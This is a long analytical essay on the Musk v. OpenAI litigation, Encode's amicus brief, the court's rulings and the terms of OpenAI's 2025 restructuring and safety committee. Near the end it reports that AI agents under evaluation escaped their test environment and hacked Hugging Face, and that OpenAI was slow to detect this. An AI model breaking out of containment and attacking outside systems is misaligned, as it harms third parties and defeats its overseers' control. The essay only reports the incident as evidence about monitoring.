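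No court seems to have ruled on OpenAI's subpoena to Encode. OpenAI could have asked a judge to order Encode to comply, but in October Kwon wrote only that the period for gathering evidence had closed. The closest ruling came in August, when the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence temporarily blocked OpenAI from seeking more information about Musk's bid and any part Meta had played in it, as Koenig (2025) reports in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*. A judge had earlier allowed some of this, but was troubled by "the scope of the discovery and potential discovery" that OpenAI was then attempting. That supports Calvin's complaint that OpenAI was asking for too much in the case generally, but it does not settle whether the requests to Encode were lawful.

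OpenAI has published no evidence that Musk funded or directed Encode. Kwon suspected a link because Encode took Musk's side and had not named all its funders. Taking Musk's side is weak evidence of a link, since Hinton also opposed the conversion but preferred to keep Musk out of it. OpenAI had a more specific reason to suspect another group, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, whose chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The elderly couple behind the company said they had named it after the street's old name, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

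The closest thing to a financial link is Russell's fee as a witness, sixteen months after he backed Encode's filing. Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported $5,000 an hour, while The Verge's *We now have a very boring expert witness testifying to AI risks* reported $4,000 for the first 40 hours and $1,500 after that. The fee was for Russell's work on the trial and is not evidence that Musk paid Encode.

OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary asked more broadly whether the backers of these groups held stakes in any of OpenAI's competitors. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, told reporters that any suggestion of an ulterior motive was false. The public has no general right to know who funds a company's critics, and Encode had good reason not to name its donors to OpenAI. But its specific denials were about Musk and Meta, so they don't settle O'Leary's question.

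## How the court treated the brief, and how the case and the conversion ended

### Permission to file

Microsoft refused to consent to Encode's brief and then filed a written opposition, which Law360 lists among the case documents. Judge Gonzalez Rogers let Encode file the brief anyway.

She also accepted a brief from Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, the subject of Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025). Jennings took no position on Musk's injunction. She told the judge that she was reviewing OpenAI's plan and would act, in court if necessary, if it went against the company's charitable purpose or gave the nonprofit an unfair price. She cited *Oberly*, the Delaware case on which Encode had based its account of directors' duties. The citation carried more weight from her because she could sue on the public's behalf, while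 Encode could only offer advice.

Musk's side replied that the Delaware attorney general's investigation was welcome but late, that the state had already failed to do its job, and that she could not protect the plaintiffs' own interests, according to Mealey's *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025). The judge accepted this reply too, in the order granting Encode leave to file its brief.

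Permission to file therefore reveals little about what a judge thinks of an argument. It puts a document on the record, where she may read it, but she need not respond to it or mention it. Gonzalez Rogers could not have agreed with both Jennings and Musk about whether Delaware was handling the matter adequately.

Judges can refuse amicus briefs, however, and Gonzalez Rogers refused one that a group of former OpenAI employees offered in April 2025. The former employees opposed the company's attempt to have Musk's suit dismissed, arguing that removing the nonprofit from control would break the commitments on which staff and donors had relied, according to MLex's *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025). Gonzalez Rogers wrote that their brief "contains factual assertions" and would not help her with the legal issues she had to decide.

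One explanation for the difference is timing. Encode wrote about an injunction, where the public interest counts, while the employees wrote about a motion to dismiss, where the judge asks only whether the plaintiff's allegations, if true, would amount to a legal claim. Another explanation is that the employees were in effect giving evidence. They described meetings, memos and promises from their time at the company without being subject to cross-examination. If Musk wanted their accounts on the record, he could have asked them for sworn statements.

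The judge's wording supports both explanations, and they overlap, since a judge who must assume that the plaintiff's facts are true does not need more facts from outsiders. But the second explanation would have counted against the employees at any stage of the case. Encode also used facts, mostly from published documents, to support an argument that neither side had developed.

### The order of 4 March 2025

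At a hearing on 4 February, the judge indicated that she would probably refuse the injunction, according to Law360's case page, *Musk v. Altman et al* (2024). She refused it a month later. Three of Musk's four requests failed for reasons unrelated to Encode. xAI had almost no evidence of a boycott. The overlaps between OpenAI's and Microsoft's boards had ended before Musk complained of them. Musk and Zilis no longer belonged to OpenAI, so they had no right to sue over self-dealing by its directors.

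On the remaining issue, the conversion, the judge for the US District Court for the Northern District of California examined Musk's emails to decide whether his gifts had created a charitable trust. In June 2015 Altman had described a nonprofit working "for the good of the world", and Musk had replied, "Agree on all." Later, when Musk seemed upset, Altman and Brockman had reassured him. But there was no gift document, and OpenAI had evidence that Musk had once considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. The judge found the emails "highly suggestive" but insufficient, and called Musk's chance of success a "toss-up".

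She then disposed of Encode's argument without mentioning it. She wrote that the other three factors in the injunction test were "derivative of, and dependent on" whether Musk's gifts had created a trust. If they had, preventing a breach of it would serve the public, but without a trust there was nothing to breach.

Because the public interest depended on the legal claim, it could not make up for doubts about that claim. Still, a toss-up looks like the kind of case the Ninth Circuit's sliding scale is for. The least satisfying part of Gonzalez Rogers's reasoning is that she set out the scale early in the order but never explained why a toss-up did not amount to "serious questions".

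Encode had described a public interest that did not depend on Musk. The judge instead took the public interest from OpenAI's certificates of incorporation, which gave the company's purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and committed it to seek to open-source that technology "when applicable". She accepted that the public would benefit from an injunction to the extent that a conversion put those aims at risk. The order mentions the dangers of AI only in a quotation from an old email of Musk's. Her version of the public interest conflicts slightly with Encode's, because a developer that puts safety first will sometimes have to keep a model private.

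The judge came closer to Hinton's complaint about tax benefits when she agreed that using "the public's money" to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit causes irreparable harm. The point came out of an exchange with Musk's lawyers at the hearing, so there is no reason to think she took it from Hinton. It is also a strange example of irreparable harm, since a company can usually repay lost tax.

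Musk damaged his own case six days after the hearing, when his lawyer sent OpenAI's board his $97.4 billion offer for all the company's assets. OpenAI argued that he could not reasonably ask a court to forbid any transfer of the charity's assets except to himself. His lawyers called the offer "entirely irrelevant". In a footnote, the judge wrote that she did not need to consider it, because Musk had failed to meet his burden anyway, but that it "does undermine the claim of irreparable harm". The offer was also awkward for Encode, which had told the same court six weeks before it that control of OpenAI was priceless.

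### How much to read into the order

Some people who wanted to stop the conversion found the order encouraging. The journalist Garrison Lovely thought the judge had doubted Musk's right to bring the claim (his standing), but had gone out of her way to signal that it might succeed if someone with standing brought it. The attorneys general were the obvious candidates. Rob Wiblin thought she sounded very sympathetic to Musk's complaint. His guest Rose Chan Loui agreed, and wondered whether the judge was signalling to the attorneys general.

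On a narrower reading, the judge said only what would follow if a trust existed, and gave no hint about whether one did. This fits the text better. In another footnote she found Musk's standing sufficient for the purposes of the motion, because courts increasingly let the person who set up a charitable trust sue to enforce it. Doubts about standing therefore cannot be why he lost on the conversion. What she lacked was proof of a trust, and an attorney general who relied on Musk's emails would have had the same gap to fill. (An attorney general could also have argued from the charity's own purpose, which Musk's gifts did not create.)

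Still, Lovely was right that this was an unusual defeat. The judge offered to try the conversion claim in the autumn of 2025, perhaps with the related contract claims, and to put everything else on hold. She cited "the public interest at stake" and the harm that an unlawful conversion could do. She expected the full case to take until 2027 or 2028. She is unlikely to have offered an early trial on a claim she thought hopeless, and OpenAI now had to plan its restructuring with a trial ahead of it.

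### The trial

The trial took place in April and May 2026, later than the judge had first offered. By then OpenAI had completed a different restructuring from the one Musk tried to stop. In a filing that April, OpenAI (2026) reminded the court that Musk had once asked for an injunction on the ground that the company lacked the attorneys general's approval. Both attorneys general had since agreed not to object.

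Musk wanted the court to undo the restructuring, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and award damages, which Capital Brief put at more than $180 billion and The Decoder (2026) at $134 billion. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had donated without conditions and that he had sued too late. OpenAI won on the second argument.

The deadline depended on the claim. The American Bazaar reported that OpenAI set out to show that any harm had occurred before 5 August 2021, 14 November 2021 or 5 August 2022. The August dates are three and two years before Musk's federal complaint, and the November date is three years before the amended complaint in which he added Microsoft.

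After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had missed the deadline, according to Michigan Public (2026). The jury was advisory, so the judge made the final decision. She adopted the jury's finding the same day and dismissed the case, citing "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding. On the verdict form, the jurors answered only questions about the time limits and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise or a trust.

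They also did not address the plan Encode had opposed. Their finding concerned only Musk and what he knew years before OpenAI published that plan in December 2024. His delay in suing would not obviously prevent an attorney general from doing so.

Musk called the outcome a calendar technicality and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. An appeal begun in mid-2026 would not normally produce a decision before 2027. It will be hard to win, because appeals judges defer to findings of fact, including findings about when someone learned something. If he does win, the case will probably go to another trial.

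### Why OpenAI changed its plan

OpenAI had dropped the December 2024 plan a year before the verdict. In its letter to California's attorney general of 15 May 2025, OpenAI said its board had decided that month to keep the nonprofit in control, after consulting civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives the attorneys general a larger role, attributing the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta.

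Their account is credible because both had power over the deal. Jennings hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine it. Bonta declined to join Musk's suit in April 2025 but continued his own review, according to Fidelity's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

Neither OpenAI, Jennings's office nor Encode itself credited the brief. Nathan Calvin of Encode and Tyler Whitmer, the lawyer who had signed the brief, both signed Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The statement thanked the signers of the April open letter (Hinton among them), former OpenAI employees, a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI and the two attorneys general, but did not mention the brief. Jennings had opened her review on 9 October 2024, eleven weeks before Encode went to court, so the brief cannot have prompted it. The brief may have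 helped to show her that Musk was not the only objector, but no evidence of that has emerged.

### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, after agreeing to 20 conditions. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff complained that the attorneys general could not "sanitize" unlawful conduct through "a hastily arranged deal", as Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reported. "Hastily" is unfair, because Jennings had spent more than a year on the deal.

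The business became a PBC, as OpenAI had always wanted, but the nonprofit kept a special class of shares, Class N, which give its board the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and the power to remove them. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), any change to the PBC's mission or sale of its main assets also needs the nonprofit's approval, and the nonprofit must give the state 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control. The nonprofit's board may choose to give up the Class N shares.

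This is much more than the December 2024 plan offered, but less than the nonprofit had before, when it controlled the management of the business. Other shareholders can now also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The two boards also had the same members, with one exception. As Not For Private Gain pointed out, the power to replace the PBC's directors means little if the people holding it are loyal mainly to the PBC.

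The safety conditions met much of Encode's main objection. The PBC's certificate of incorporation allows directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and expressly excludes stockholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. In the earlier example of a model that could help someone make a pathogen, the PBC's directors could no longer weigh the $4 billion in lost sales against the danger, and the committee could order the six-month delay itself. If commercial reasons kept the committee from acting, an attorney general could step in, because the committee's members are directors of a charity.

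But the directors must put the mission first, which is not quite the same as putting safety first. A director who sincerely believed an early release would do humanity more good could still vote for it. The rule also applies only to "safety and security", and OpenAI has not publicly explained what that phrase covers. On everything else, including lobbying, the PBC's directors may balance the mission against profit in the usual way.

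The stop-and-assist commitment remained in OpenAI's Charter after the conversion. California required the PBC to publish the Charter, and Delaware required the PBC to use the Charter's principles in carrying out the mission. A lawyer in Jennings's office described the Charter as one of the key concessions. But OpenAI did not write the commitment into the PBC's certificate, and Not For Private Gain concluded that the commitment does not legally bind the company. Its trigger is vague and OpenAI has announced no plan for carrying it out, so it remains about as firm as it was in 2018.

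The power to cancel all equity has probably gone. Neither California's memorandum nor Delaware's announcement provides for it, and it would be hard to reconcile with the ordinary shares that OpenAI restructured itself to sell. The loss may matter less than it sounds, because even a brave board would wipe out every investor only as a last resort, while a committee that can delay one model might actually do so.

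The nonprofit clearly lost some of its control over AGI, which Encode had also called priceless. OpenAI had once reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern and excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights to the company's technology, but both protections ended. The nonprofit received 26% of the new company's shares, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant would reward the nonprofit for favouring speed, when its job is to be cautious.

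### The terms in practice

Robert Weissman, a critic of the restructuring, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. At Musk's trial, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony partly answers Weissman, but without knowing which models were involved or why, it is hard to tell whether the committee stopped anything dangerous.

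In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was evaluating had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible. In a September review that Encode co-signed, Not For Private Gain (2026) judged the company "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule. The incident is good evidence of poor monitoring but weaker evidence of a breach, because the rule governs what directors may consider, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what they considered or whether they told the committee about earlier warning signs.

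The review's complaint about resources is easier to check. The committee consists of part-time directors, and the review found no public sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the PBC, although it had hired people to give away money. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC "ensures safety". The attorneys general also gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to appoint a second director who, like Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board. As of September, OpenAI had not named one.
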